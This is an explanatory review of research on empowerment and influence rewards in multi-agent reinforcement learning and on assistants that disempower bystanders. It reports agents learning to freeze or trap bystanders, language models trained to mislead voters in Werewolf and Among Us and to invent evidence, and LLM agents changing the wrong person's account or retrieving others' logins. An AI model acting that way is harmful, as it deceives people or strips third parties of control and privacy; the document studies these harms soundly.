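In 2016, Guckelsberger and colleagues published a general rule for any number of agents. It gives each agent a weight and a sign but includes no method for choosing either. If such a rule decided who got the car in Ana and Ben's house, the same person would get it every day if their weights differed even slightly.

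In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a robot to cross a space with five simulated pedestrians. Its reward gave three quarters of the weight to the pedestrians' empowerment and one quarter to the robot's own task of reaching a goal without collisions or uncomfortably close passes.

With the empowerment robot, pedestrians took 9.1 seconds on average to reach their destinations, the same as when they could not see the robot and so never made way for it. They took 10.7 seconds when the robot used a rival method without empowerment. The robot itself took 10.9 seconds with empowerment and 10.6 with the rival method. In a simulator, 30 people each steered one of the pedestrians and rated the robot's social behaviour. They rated the empowerment robot highest of the three versions they tried.

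A short wait by the robot spared the pedestrians much longer delays, so control over the walking space was far from zero-sum. But because the published travel times are averages over all the pedestrians, they cannot show whether the robot helped some of them at the expense of others.

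## Does rewarding influence over others take control away from them?

The companion in the dungeon game stayed close to the player because part of its score measured how much it could affect what the player sensed. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more direct incentive for agents that learn by trial and error. An agent earns this social influence reward when its action changes what another agent does next. The paper calls this a social form of empowerment because the agent gains control over another's behaviour. Whether the other agent loses control depends on how the influence works.

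### What the other agent would have done

To calculate the reward, a program compares how another agent is likely to act, given what the first agent did, with how it would act on average if the first agent had done other things instead. In situation $s$, agent $k$'s influence reward is

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s)\,\big\|\,p(a_j \mid s)\,\big], \qquad p(a_j \mid s) = \sum_{\tilde a_k} p(a_j \mid \tilde a_k, s)\,p(\tilde a_k \mid s)$$

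Here $a_k$ is the action agent $k$ took, $\tilde a_k$ ranges over the actions it could have taken, and $a_j$ is the other agent's action. The divergence $D_{KL}[p\|q] = \sum p\log_2(p/q)$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are the same. The agent's total reward is a weighted sum of $c_k$ and its task reward.

Suppose Ana goes to the market one morning in four, and Ben always does the same. Someone who doesn't know where Ana is would give Ben a one in four chance of being at the market. When Ana goes, Ben is certain to go too, so she earns $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. On other days she earns $\log_2(4/3) = 0.42$ bits. Her average is 0.81 bits.

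This average is the mutual information between their actions. To see why, we weight each possible reward by how often agent $k$ takes the action that earns it:

$$\sum_{a_k} p(a_k \mid s)\sum_{a_j} p(a_j \mid a_k, s)\log_2\frac{p(a_j \mid a_k, s)}{p(a_j \mid s)} = \sum_{a_k, a_j} p(a_k, a_j \mid s)\log_2\frac{p(a_k, a_j \mid s)}{p(a_k \mid s)\,p(a_j \mid s)}$$

The two probabilities in front of the logarithm multiply to give the joint probability of the two actions, and we multiply the top and bottom of the fraction by $p(a_k \mid s)$. The right-hand side is the definition of $I(A_k; A_j \mid s)$.

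The weights come from the policy that agent $k$ actually follows, so Ana would earn nothing if she went to the market every morning.

Mutual information is also symmetric, so it can be high because Ana follows Ben. The simplest version of the reward rules this out by having the influencer act first. The problem matters when the aim is to disrupt a team. *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) points out that an attacker that maximizes mutual information may follow its victims instead of disrupting them.

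### Apples and signals

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games, each with five agents that see only part of the map. An agent earns a point for each apple it collects. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so agents that pick too quickly deplete the supply. In Cleanup, apples appear only if an agent cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. Agents can also fire a beam. The agent that fires it loses 1 point, and any agent it hits loses 50. Each agent gains in the short run by picking as fast as it can, but all five do better if they cooperate.

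The reward had three versions. In the first, some agents earned it for their movements, and the program looked up how the others would have reacted. In the second, agents earned it only for the symbols they sent each other. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' reactions and calculated its own reward from the predictions. The table gives the group's total score at the end of training. It includes standard learners and an earlier method, inequity aversion, which penalizes agents whose scores differ too much from the others'.

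| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learners | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through movements | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through symbols | 166 | 951 |
| Influence with predicted reactions | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the standard learners, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. In the first version, letting agents see each other's actions helped somewhat even without the reward.

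One high-scoring Cleanup group had a single influencer. The other agents wandered while they waited for apples, but the influencer moved only when it was going for one. A nearby agent that saw it move could therefore tell that there was an apple just outside its own view. When the influencer stayed away from the orchard, an agent cleaning the river could infer that no apples had appeared yet. The influencer earned its reward because its movements gave the others information they could act on.

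A Harvest group can have a high total score even if one agent never learns to pick apples, because four agents strip the land more slowly than five. Jaques and colleagues left out such runs. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes earlier work on a version of Harvest where a beam temporarily removes agents from play. Agents learned to remove their rivals, and the apples lasted because fewer agents were left to pick them. An agent has no empowerment while it is out of play, so a group's harvest can be sustainable while some of its members have no control.

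Jaques and colleagues also weighted each total by how equally the agents shared it, and the influence versions still scored highest. Agents trained to maximize the group's total shared it much less equally. In Cleanup, whenever such a group scored more than 20, at least one member ended with nothing.

### Equal influence, opposite effects

These scores are apple counts, and none of the experiments measured the influenced agents' empowerment. A small example shows that the same amount of influence can raise or lower their empowerment. Every morning, Ben walks to one of two trees, and we measure his control over what he brings home.

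In the first case, only one tree has apples each day, and a coin toss decides which. Ben can't see the trees from the house. Whichever way he goes, he finds apples half the time, so he has no control over whether he brings any home. Ana can see the trees, and she points to the one with apples. Ben can now choose between apples and nothing, which gives him 1 bit of control. He wants apples, so he goes where she points.

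In the second case, the left tree always has apples and the right tree always has pears. Ben can choose his fruit, so he has 1 bit of empowerment. Ana then tosses a coin to decide which of the two paths to park across. Ben has to take the other path, so he has no control over which fruit he gets.

| What Ana does | Her influence on Ben's action | Ben's empowerment without her | Ben's empowerment with her |
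|---|---|---|---|
| Points to the apples | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Blocks a path | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Ana earns the same reward whether she points or parks, because Ben goes left half the time and her action determines which way he goes. Pointing affects his choice but leaves both paths open, while parking removes one. The influence reward depends only on how strongly his actions respond to hers, which is a form of what Abel and colleagues call plasticity. Shah and colleagues note that the reward also does not depend on whether the influence benefits either agent.

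Ben's empowerment rises in the first case only if we calculate it from what he knows. Someone who can see the trees knows what each path will lead to on any given morning, so by their calculation Ben had 1 bit all along. His effective empowerment doesn't rise either, because he now brings home apples every day.

The influence reward gives an agent one reason to leave others some freedom. Ana's influence on Ben cannot exceed the entropy of his actions, so she has none if he can't move. In another experiment by Jaques and colleagues, one agent is trapped in a box, and a second agent can open the box or pick apples. An agent with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of trials, usually within the first few steps, while a standard learner never opened it.

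But the apples in that experiment never ran out, so the freed agent took nothing from its rescuer. An agent that could shut the box again would also earn a reward for influence by doing so, because shutting it would also change what the other agent did next.

### Listeners with other goals

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that one agent might influence another uncooperatively, but they argue that influencing others through messages avoids this problem. A message can't block anyone's path. In their experiments, the agents receiving messages learned how to move solely from the points they earned in the game, so they had no reason to respond to a message unless it was useful.

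The results fit this argument. Agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest across 100 combinations of settings and runs. Settings in which agents learn well may have raised both correlations. An agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than a tenth of time steps, as we would expect if listeners respond only when it helps them.

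The argument assumes that speakers and listeners interact repeatedly, so a speaker that misleads its listeners loses influence. Games with hidden roles give some speakers a reason to mislead. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to play a version of Among Us. Four crewmates try to finish their tasks and vote out a fifth player, the imposter, who is killing them. After each message, the program prompts the living crewmates to say whom they suspect. A crewmate earns a reward if its message raised their total belief that the true imposter is guilty. An imposter earns the same reward with the sign reversed, so it gains when its message lowers that belief.

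The full training method doubled the crewmates' win rate compared with training on the game's own rewards. Most of that improvement came from teaching crewmates to identify the imposter, and the reward for persuasive messages added little. Crewmates often accused the right player but sometimes invented the evidence. Imposters learned to accuse other players, and crewmates who had not seen the murder sometimes believed them. Against imposters trained this way, crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games.

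In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the rewarded influence works directly against the players who respond to it. A language model plays the Minion in One Night Werewolf, who knows which player is the werewolf and wins if the others vote for someone else. The model chooses a scapegoat and earns a reward when the others vote for that player. During training, the rate of votes for the scapegoat rose in all five models, by between 2.1% and 28.7%, and the werewolf side's win rate rose by between 4.1% and 48.0%.

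Zhang and colleagues measured influence more directly in another game, Avalon. The other players voted on a proposed team once without the model's message and once after reading it. All five models became 10.6% to 21.3% better at getting their intended result.

Persuasion can also harm the persuader's own side. When Zhang and colleagues told one model on the good side in Werewolf to plan its influence on others, its win rate fell from 21% to 12%. The rate rose to 34% when they also told it to track who was likely to be a werewolf.

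A misled voter loses the game but can still vote for anybody. Ben would be in the same position if Ana always pointed to the tree without apples. If he trusted her, he would come home with nothing every day, but his empowerment would still be 1 bit, because a signal that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. It would be zero only if her pointing had nothing to do with where the apples were.

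Persuading some voters can still take control from other people. In Among Us, once most players have settled on a scapegoat, a single remaining vote no longer changes the result. The player they vote out can do nothing more in the game.

Other researchers count influence as positive or negative depending on whether it raises or lowers the other agent's reward. One term in *PIMAEX* (2025) gives an influencer a share of the other agent's gains or losses, in proportion to its influence on the action that produced them. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) rewards an agent for responding in kind. If Ben has raised Ana's expected reward, she earns a bonus for raising his, and if he has lowered it, she earns one for lowering his.

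Both rules depend on reward and not on the number of options. Under the sharing rule, Ana would earn as much for parking as for pointing if Ben liked pears as much as apples.

### Influence that an agent need not use

In purely cooperative tasks, the influence reward has a different drawback, because agents must vary their actions to earn it even after finding the action that works best. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes rewarding transfer empowerment instead. This depends on how much an agent could affect another's next action, so the agent doesn't have to vary its own actions to earn the reward.

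In the main test, a speaker sees the target and sends symbols to a listener, who has to reach it. The easy version has three landmarks and three symbols, so each symbol can stand for one landmark. The hard version has six landmarks, five symbols and six obstacles that only the speaker can see, so the speaker has to steer the listener. The table compares both extra rewards with a standard method for training cooperative agents.

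| Extra reward | Reached target, easy | Reached target, hard | Hit an obstacle, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 40.5% | 49.4% |
| Social influence | 88.0% | 31.5% | 51.2% |
| Transfer empowerment | 91.1% | 61.1% | 31.1% |

In a 2022 study by van der Heiden and colleagues, transfer empowerment helped only when the speaker had to steer the listener, and it worsened performance in the easiest task. There, the listener's average distance from the target was 0.41 with transfer empowerment and 0.22 with no extra reward. In the hardest task, the distances were 0.44 and 0.52. The influence reward led to the largest distances in both tasks, 0.72 and 1.08, but the comparison is uneven because those agents learned separately while the others shared information during training.

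They then tested how closely a trained listener obeyed by repeating one symbol for ten steps. With transfer empowerment, each symbol produced its own movement, except one that made the listener stop, so the speaker had almost perfect control. This helped both agents because they shared a goal and the speaker could see more. But transfer empowerment does not depend on the speaker's goal, so a hostile speaker might be able to steer such a listener just as easily.

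The 2020 study also treated the whole group as a single agent and rewarded its members for their combined control over the next state. In a task where three agents had to reach three different landmarks without colliding, this group reward cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3%, while the social influence reward raised it to 70.3%. In a driving simulator, the group reward cut the rate of collisions between three cars at road junctions from 12.7% to 5.6%.

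Agents that crowd together have little room to manoeuvre, so in these tasks the group's control and each member's control probably rise together. This need not hold in general, because the measure of the group's control would be just as high if one member controlled everything the group controls.

### Penalizing other agents' power

A team whose members respond reliably to each other can fail if one of them makes a mistake or turns hostile. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore penalize agents for leaving their reward at another agent's mercy. They define agent $j$'s power over agent $i$ as the most that $j$ could cost $i$ by misbehaving for one step:

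$$\text{power}(i, j \mid s) = U_i(s) - \min_{a_j} U_i(s, a_j)$$

$U_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s expected task reward if all agents follow their usual policies. $U_i(s, a_j)$ is the same expectation if agent $j$ takes action $a_j$ now and then returns to its usual policy. Each agent maximizes its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the power that others hold over it, summed over all steps.

In one small game, a risky action earns 3 points, or nothing if the other player attacks. A safe action always earns 2. The other player has 3 points of power over someone who takes the risk and none over someone who plays safe. With a penalty of $\lambda$ for each point of that power, the risky action scores $3 - 3\lambda$ and the safe one scores 2, so the safe action is better if $\lambda$ is above one third.

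Li and Dennis prove that every finite game has a stable set of policies for any $\lambda$. Nash's theorem doesn't cover this case directly, because the penalty makes payoffs depend on the players' strategies. Their proof replaces the penalty with a small chance that an adversary takes over another player for one step. Of their two training methods, SBPR uses such random takeovers, while PRIM subtracts the penalty at every step.

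They tested both in a kitchen modelled on Overcooked. One cook can reach only onions and the other only tomatoes, and each soup needs three of the same ingredient. Each cook has a private pot, and they share a closer one. The pair can make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot, and eight if both keep to their own. But the cook who passes the shared pot could drop in the wrong ingredient, and nobody can take it out. The table gives the results for $\lambda = 0.25$.

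| Training | Task reward | Power over first cook | Power over second cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |

With PRIM, the cooks earned about a tenth less reward, and each cook's power over the other fell by about 60%. The drop in reward is consistent with the cooks making eight soups instead of nine. If so, the penalty ended their rivalry over the shared pot by leading them to leave it unused.

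The same trade is more attractive when the possible damage is large. Li and Dennis set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 in a second kitchen, where mixing the ingredients caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000 points. Cooks trained only on the task earned 104.7, but each had an average power of about 140,000 or more over the other. Cooks trained with PRIM earned 94.2, and each one's average power over the other was below 140. SBPR left the power high, probably because a takeover in one step out of 10,000 was too rare for the cooks to learn from.

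The penalty can also discourage agents from relying on help. Suppose bringing home apples is worth 1 to Ben. If he goes where Ana points, he can expect 1, but she could send him to the wrong tree, so her power over him is 1 and his score is $1 - \lambda$. If he ignores her, he can expect 0.5 and she has no power over him. When $\lambda$ is above 0.5, he does better to ignore her and give up the control that her signal gave him.

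When Ana parks across a path, the penalty may not capture any of Ben's loss of control. If Ben likes apples and pears equally, he is just as well off whichever path she blocks, so her power over his reward is zero even though he can no longer choose which fruit he gets.

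## What happens to other people when an assistant maximizes one person's control?

A penalty based on Ben's reward can miss his loss of control, and an assistant that maximizes only Ana's empowerment ignores that loss entirely. Yang and colleagues measured how often such assistants reduce another person's control in small simulated worlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. Assistants that maximized the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what the assistants could do. Assistants that worked towards the user's known goal did so in 49% to 96% of layouts.

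The idea came from caregiving. In a one-page abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) pointed out that a carer may want to support someone's autonomy in general rather than help with a particular task. Maximizing the person's empowerment suits that aim, but other caregivers and family members may share the space.

### A loss relative to another assistant

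Suppose an assistant works for Ana in a space she shares with Ben. Yang and colleagues add up Ben's effective empowerment over all the steps of an episode:

$$J_B(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathfrak{E}_B(S_t; \pi_A)\right]$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy, $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $\gamma$ gives later steps slightly less weight. Bystander disempowerment is the difference between this total and the one Ben would have had with a reference assistant in the same place:

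$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

If $D_B$ is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered Ben. Suppose Ben stands in a dead-end hallway. He can reach 8 places while the hallway is open and 2 while a box blocks it. The trained assistant blocks it at the start of a 50-step episode, and the reference assistant would have left it open. Ben then loses 2 bits of empowerment at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the experiments, $D_B$ comes to 79 bits.

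Only the assistant learns, while Ana and Ben follow fixed rules. Any control Ben loses is an externality, meaning a harm to someone whom the decision-maker's objective leaves out. In the rule for the shared charger, Ben's control has a weight of zero, so any gain in Ana's control is enough to justify an action, however much Ben loses.

### Do small tradeoffs add up?

Yang and colleagues call an assistant's action a local tradeoff if it raises the user's prospects of control and lowers the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. For action $a$ in state $s$, Ana's gain and Ben's loss are

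$$g_U(s,a) = Q_U(s,a;\pi_A) - V_U(s;\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\ell_B(s,a) = V_B(s;\pi_{\text{ref}}) - Q_B(s,a;\pi_A)$$

$V$ is the total control a person can expect from state $s$ onwards if the reference assistant is in charge. $Q$ is the total control they can expect if the trained assistant takes action $a$ and then follows its own policy. The action is a local tradeoff if Ana gains at least $\delta_U$ and Ben loses at least $\delta_B$, with both thresholds above zero.

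The theorem is that a trained assistant disempowers the bystander if it makes enough of these tradeoffs to outweigh whatever the bystander gains in other ways. Let $\eta$ be the expected number of times per episode that the trained assistant takes a local tradeoff action, over and above how often the reference assistant would have taken one in the same states. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be an upper limit on the bystander's gains outside those actions. Then

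$$\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}} \;\Rightarrow\; D_B > 0$$

The tradeoffs reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least $\eta\,\delta_B$ in total, and the gains add back at most $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$, so the bystander ends up with less.

This reasoning works only if the separate losses can be added up, and with these definitions they cannot. For example, a trained assistant might work for Ana, while a reference assistant does nothing. With the reference assistant, Ben's control over the evening totals 10 bits. The trained assistant first unlocks a door. If it stopped there, Ben's total would be 13 bits. Instead, it wheels a trolley to Ana's room in four steps, and the last step blocks one of Ben's routes, which lowers his total by 1 bit to 12.

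Each of the four trolley steps is a local tradeoff with a loss of 1 bit, because a reference assistant in the same position would have left the trolley where it was and Ben with 1 bit more. These losses add up to 4 bits, and Ben's only gain elsewhere is at the door, where his prospects rise from 10 bits to 12. Since 4 is greater than 2, the theorem implies that he loses control overall, but he has gained 2 bits, because the sum counts a single loss four times.

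The full proof avoids this contradiction by defining the offsetting gains as whatever is left of the difference between the two assistants after the tradeoff losses are removed. In the example, the remainder is 6 bits, so the condition fails and the theorem makes no prediction. But calculating the remainder requires both of Ben's totals, and subtracting one from the other already gives $D_B$, so under this definition the assumption contains the conclusion.

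The losses at each step do sum to the total loss if we assume that the reference assistant takes over after each action. Ben then gains 3 bits when the door is unlocked, loses nothing in the first three trolley steps and loses 1 bit in the last, which gives the correct net gain of 2 bits. A theorem using this measure could treat the losses at individual steps as evidence about the whole sequence.

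Yang and colleagues also consider the special case where the assistant controls a bottleneck. The blocked hallway shows why bottlenecks matter more than most obstacles. Ben loses 2 bits as soon as the box blocks the hallway, the loss lasts as long as the box stays there, and little else in a small grid could make up for it. The theorem describes when harm occurs, but experiments are needed to find out how often an assistant trained for one person will cause it.

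### Disempower-Grid

Yang and colleagues built a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid. In the main experiment, each world is a 5-by-5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal tile by the shortest route, score a point on arrival and get a new goal. Neither person's score depends on the other's, so they have no reason to compete except for space.

The assistant trains for 250 rounds, each with 100 episodes of 50 steps. Some versions have a body, so they take up a tile and must stand next to a box to move it. Others have no body and can move any box on the grid. The most capable version can also freeze the bystander in place.

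Yang and colleagues trained assistants on one of two objectives. The first maximized the user's empowerment over the next three steps. The second, which they call "goal inference", gave the assistant a higher reward the more likely the user was to reach their goal. Despite the name, this assistant doesn't need to infer the goal, because its observations include it. For each of four levels of capability, the table gives the share of 100 computer-generated layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

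| Capability level | Maximizes user's empowerment | Knows user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 49% |
| 2 | 56% | 61% |
| 3 | 31% | 58% |
| 4 (can freeze the bystander) | 27% | 96% |

Yang and colleagues compared such rates with chi-square tests, which give the probability that chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed. For the difference between the two objectives, that probability is 0.40 at level 1 and 0.47 at level 2, so the small gaps there could easily be chance. At levels 3 and 4 it is below 0.001. For both objectives, the variation between levels is also too large to be chance. Because both objectives were tested on the same layouts, a test that paired the results by layout would be more sensitive and might also detect a difference between the objectives at levels 1 and 2.

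The percentages measure how often the loss occurs, not how large it is. They also come from layouts that make the loss more likely. The program that generates the layouts looks for a starting tile with few open neighbours, puts the user there and places boxes around it. It then keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's shortest path to the goal. The user therefore has a lot of control to gain, while the bystander starts with a clear route that could be lost. If both people began with room to move, an assistant would have less reason to shift the boxes.

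An earlier version of the paper, from November 2025, used hand-designed layouts, each with a hallway too narrow for two. It had no theorem and left the conditions for disempowerment to future work. The user and bystander were learning agents that had practised alongside a randomly acting assistant, whereas in the revision they plan their routes. The earlier version also tested four objectives, none of which used the user's goal, and each led the assistant to disempower the bystander in all four example grids. The revision adds a comparison with an assistant that knows the user's goal, and finds that this assistant can do more harm to the bystander. The problem is therefore not limited to objectives that ignore goals, although the 2025 results made it look that way.

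The November version included one systematic variation, in which Yang and colleagues kept the walls and boxes of one grid fixed and tried 110 combinations of positions for the goal and the key people needed to enter it. The empowerment assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal's position kept the assistant from pushing a box into the hallway. The result held whether or not the two people had the same goal, which suggests that it came from the shape of the space rather than a conflict over what should happen.

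### How bystanders lose control

The assistants disempowered bystanders in four ways. First, an assistant with a body sometimes stood on the bystander's goal. This reduces the bystander's empowerment only slightly, since someone who could reach 8 tiles (3 bits) can still reach 7 (2.81 bits), but it keeps them from the tile they are heading for.

An assistant could also create a bottleneck. In an example from the November version, the assistant pushed a box to its right to give the user more room, and the box trapped the bystander in the hallway. The assistant could also pull boxes, but it never pulled this one back because doing so would not have raised its reward. Control over the hallway was not rivalrous here, since the user would have benefited just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without touching the box. The assistant had no reason to look for that alternative.

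Some bystanders stayed trapped behind boxes that the assistant could have moved. The assistant is rewarded for freeing the user but not the bystander. This counts as disempowerment even if the assistant didn't put the boxes there, as long as the reference assistant would have moved them more often.

Finally, the assistant could freeze the bystander, for four steps at a time in the November version. In that version's example grid, it froze the bystander more often as training went on, although its reward contained only the user's empowerment. As freezing increased, the user's control rose and the bystander's fell.

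In the revised experiment, knowing the user's goal made the last level far more harmful, probably because the assistant then has only one route to keep clear. Once it has moved the boxes, the bystander is the only thing on the grid that can still delay the user, and freezing the bystander has no downside for the user. An empowerment assistant is rewarded for the number of tiles the user could reach within three steps, so a bystander farther away doesn't affect its reward. A nearby bystander takes up a tile whether frozen or not, and one frozen in a doorway is worse for the user than one about to walk through it. Moving another box will often open up more tiles than freezing somebody.

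The rates also fell for the empowerment assistant at the two highest levels, so greater capability did not always increase harm. An assistant that can move boxes more freely has more ways to help the user, including some that don't affect the bystander. One that can only push may have to shove a box into the hallway to free the user. An assistant without a body also cannot physically block anyone itself.

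Reducing an assistant's abilities therefore doesn't reliably protect bystanders. In the November experiments, an assistant that could push but not pull helped the user less than one that could do both, yet the bystander lost about as much. Yang and colleagues suggest that, with the right objective, a more capable assistant could help the user with less harm to others. The table only partly supports this. The empowerment objective doesn't favour harmless ways of helping over harmful ones, so the lower rates depend on harmless ways happening to be the most rewarding in these grids.

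### What the bits measure

On a literal reading of the definition, these bystanders have close to zero bits of effective empowerment, like the driver who always goes to work, because they walk to a known goal by the shortest route. An assistant could not lower this number much further.

Yang and colleagues used a program that instead calculates how much the bystander's first move reveals about the tile where the bystander ends up. For each move open to the bystander, the program simulates many short futures that begin with that move. Everyone else, including the assistant, moves at random on the first step, and everyone, including the bystander, moves at random on the remaining steps. The program records only the bystander's final tile from each simulation.

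In an example comparing the measures, Ben can step left or right and looks three steps ahead, with nobody else nearby. The pocket has two tiles, and stepping into its end wall leaves him where he is.

| Ben's situation | Empowerment (bits) | Information in three random moves (bits) | Information in the first move only (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a long corridor | 2 | 1.81 | 0.31 |
| In a pocket of two tiles | 1 | 1 | 0 |
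| Frozen | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the corridor, Ben can reach four different tiles in three moves, which is 2 bits. If he makes all three moves at random and we count all of them, they carry 1.81 bits. The program counts only the first move and treats the other two as noise, which leaves 0.31 bits. In the pocket, a single random step erases all information about the first move, so the program gives Ben the same score as if he were frozen, even though he can still choose between two tiles. The program can therefore detect that an assistant has shut somebody in, but its scores understate how much control the person had before and has afterwards.

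A more serious problem is that the calculation ignores the trained assistant's policy. Suppose an assistant always closes the hallway when Ben walks towards it. Until then, the hallway is open and the calculation simulates an assistant that moves at random, so it assigns Ben nearly full control of a passage he can never use. In any given state, Ben's measured empowerment is the same whichever assistant he lives with, even one that always makes way for him. The totals under two assistants can differ only because the assistants bring about different states.

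This weakens one argument for the measure. Earlier research on side effects checked whether an AI system's actions made some states unreachable. Yang and colleagues argue that empowerment is more informative, because it also falls when a bystander can still end up in a state but can no longer choose to. If the assistant decides each morning which room Ben works in, he may still use every room without choosing any of them. The definition captures this loss, but the program measures it only if the assistant's decision leaves a physical trace, such as a box in a doorway, that limits what Ben could do next.

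The choice of reference assistant also matters. Yang and colleagues used one that acts at random. It pushes boxes around, freeing people who are stuck and blocking people who are not. Suppose Ben has 2 bits of empowerment when his path is clear and none when it is blocked.

| Ben's way at the start | Reference assistant | Ben's average with it (bits) | What the trained assistant does | Ben's average with it (bits) | Loss per step (bits) |
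|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Random, clears it half the time | 1 | Never touches it | 0 | 1 |
| Blocked | Does nothing | 0 | Never touches it | 0 | 0 |
| Clear | Random, blocks it half the time | 1 | Blocks it a quarter of the time | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Clear | Does nothing | 2 | Blocks it a quarter of the time | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Compared with an assistant that acts at random, one that leaves Ben alone counts as disempowering him if he starts out trapped, and one that blocks his way a quarter of the time counts as empowering him if he starts out free. Comparing with an assistant that does nothing reverses both verdicts. This second comparison fits better if harming people means making them worse off than they would have been without the assistant, while the first fits better if people are entitled to some share of its help.

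The difference is likely to be largest at level 4, where the random assistant can also freeze people. If freezing were one of its 18 actions and lasted four steps, it would keep the bystander frozen about a fifth of the time. A trained assistant that froze the bystander less often than that could appear to have given them control. Part of the drop to 27% under the empowerment objective may therefore come from the random assistant's freezing rather than from the trained assistant doing less harm. The 96% under the other objective is more striking for the same reason.

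Bystanders in these experiments also never learn. They plan routes round the boxes, but they don't learn to avoid a hallway that the assistant keeps closing or to wait until it has finished. Yang and colleagues chose this to show that disempowerment can arise in the simplest setting, and they acknowledge that real people might change their behaviour. Such changes could reduce Ben's loss if he finds another way through, or make it permanent if he stops going to that part of the building. People can also object, and a team that kept losing its meeting rooms to a manager's scheduling assistant would probably complain long before 250 rounds of training were over.

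The experiments show that an assistant can learn to shut in or freeze a bystander without any reward for doing so, in several kinds of simulated world and with more than one objective. The rates come from one family of small grids and one reference assistant, so they are not an estimate of how often real assistants would do the same.

### Assistants built on language models

Language-model assistants that answer email and change bookings act in environments that several people share. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies in which an assistant built around one user came to involve other people, and identifies 118 distinct risks in five domains. The risks are that an assistant confuses who said what, passes one person's information to another, coordinates group plans badly, loses track of who has authority over what,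 or disturbs relationships between people.

None of these domains is defined as a loss of control measured in bits, although some of the risks would probably reduce people's control. For example, scheduling agents committed to plans before finding out whether everyone affected was available, much like the meeting room case. The studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed tested a remedy for only 32 of the 118 risks.

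Most of this research concerns people who deal with the assistant themselves. Of the 123 roles that Chen and colleagues recorded, 100 belonged to people who used the assistant, communicated with its user through it or shared the system it ran on. The other 23 belonged to people it affected indirectly. In Anthropic's Project Deal, where agents negotiated 186 deals worth just over $4,000, even the people with weaker agents had one acting for them. A bystander, by contrast, has no agent in the exchange and may not know that it is taking place.

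In two experiments from late 2026, an agent working for one person can change something that belongs to another, which is closer to the bystander's situation. The grid assistants received the bystander's position at every step but gave it no weight, whereas a language-model agent may not detect that a second person is involved.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents requests such as to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two were under that name, and varied what the agent's search returned. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent went ahead without asking which record the user meant. The 36 earlier agents come from many vendors, and the newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

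| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |
| One reservation and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One reservation and a note that others may match | 79% | 3% to 14% |
| One reservation, with no sign of a second | 79% | 93% to 100% |

When only one reservation existed, the earlier agents went ahead in 80% of runs, so a note that others might match made almost no difference to them. The newest models looked up the second reservation whenever the search reported a count, and then never went ahead. They still went ahead when nothing pointed to a second reservation, and Zhao and colleagues prove that no agent could do better. If everything an agent can look up is the same whether there is one matching record or two, it must be just as likely to act before asking its first question with two records as with one. Even an agent that cared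 a great deal about the other Sophia Silva would be no safer for her unless it also asked questions when there was only one matching record.

The team then modified a standard test of retail service agents by adding a second customer with the same name and postal code as the person making the request. When the search returned the other customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A search that required the customer's street prevented the confusion, and agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postal code.

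These errors take control away from a bystander, whose order now depends on what a stranger said to an agent. The user gains nothing, because their own order doesn't change. Both people lose, so control over the two accounts is not rivalrous.

Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, studied agents that serve many people and keep notes from past sessions in a shared memory. A note written while the agent worked for Alice may contain her password, and the agent may find it while working for Bob. They used AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users, and put 763 past logins into one memory. In the main setting, the agent searched this memory and retrieved somebody else's login for 84.7% of the apps that a task required.

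The agents rarely used these logins, even though they had access to them. One model, DeepSeek Flash, acted in another person's account in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in 3 of 60 when the notes stated the login as a fact about the current user.

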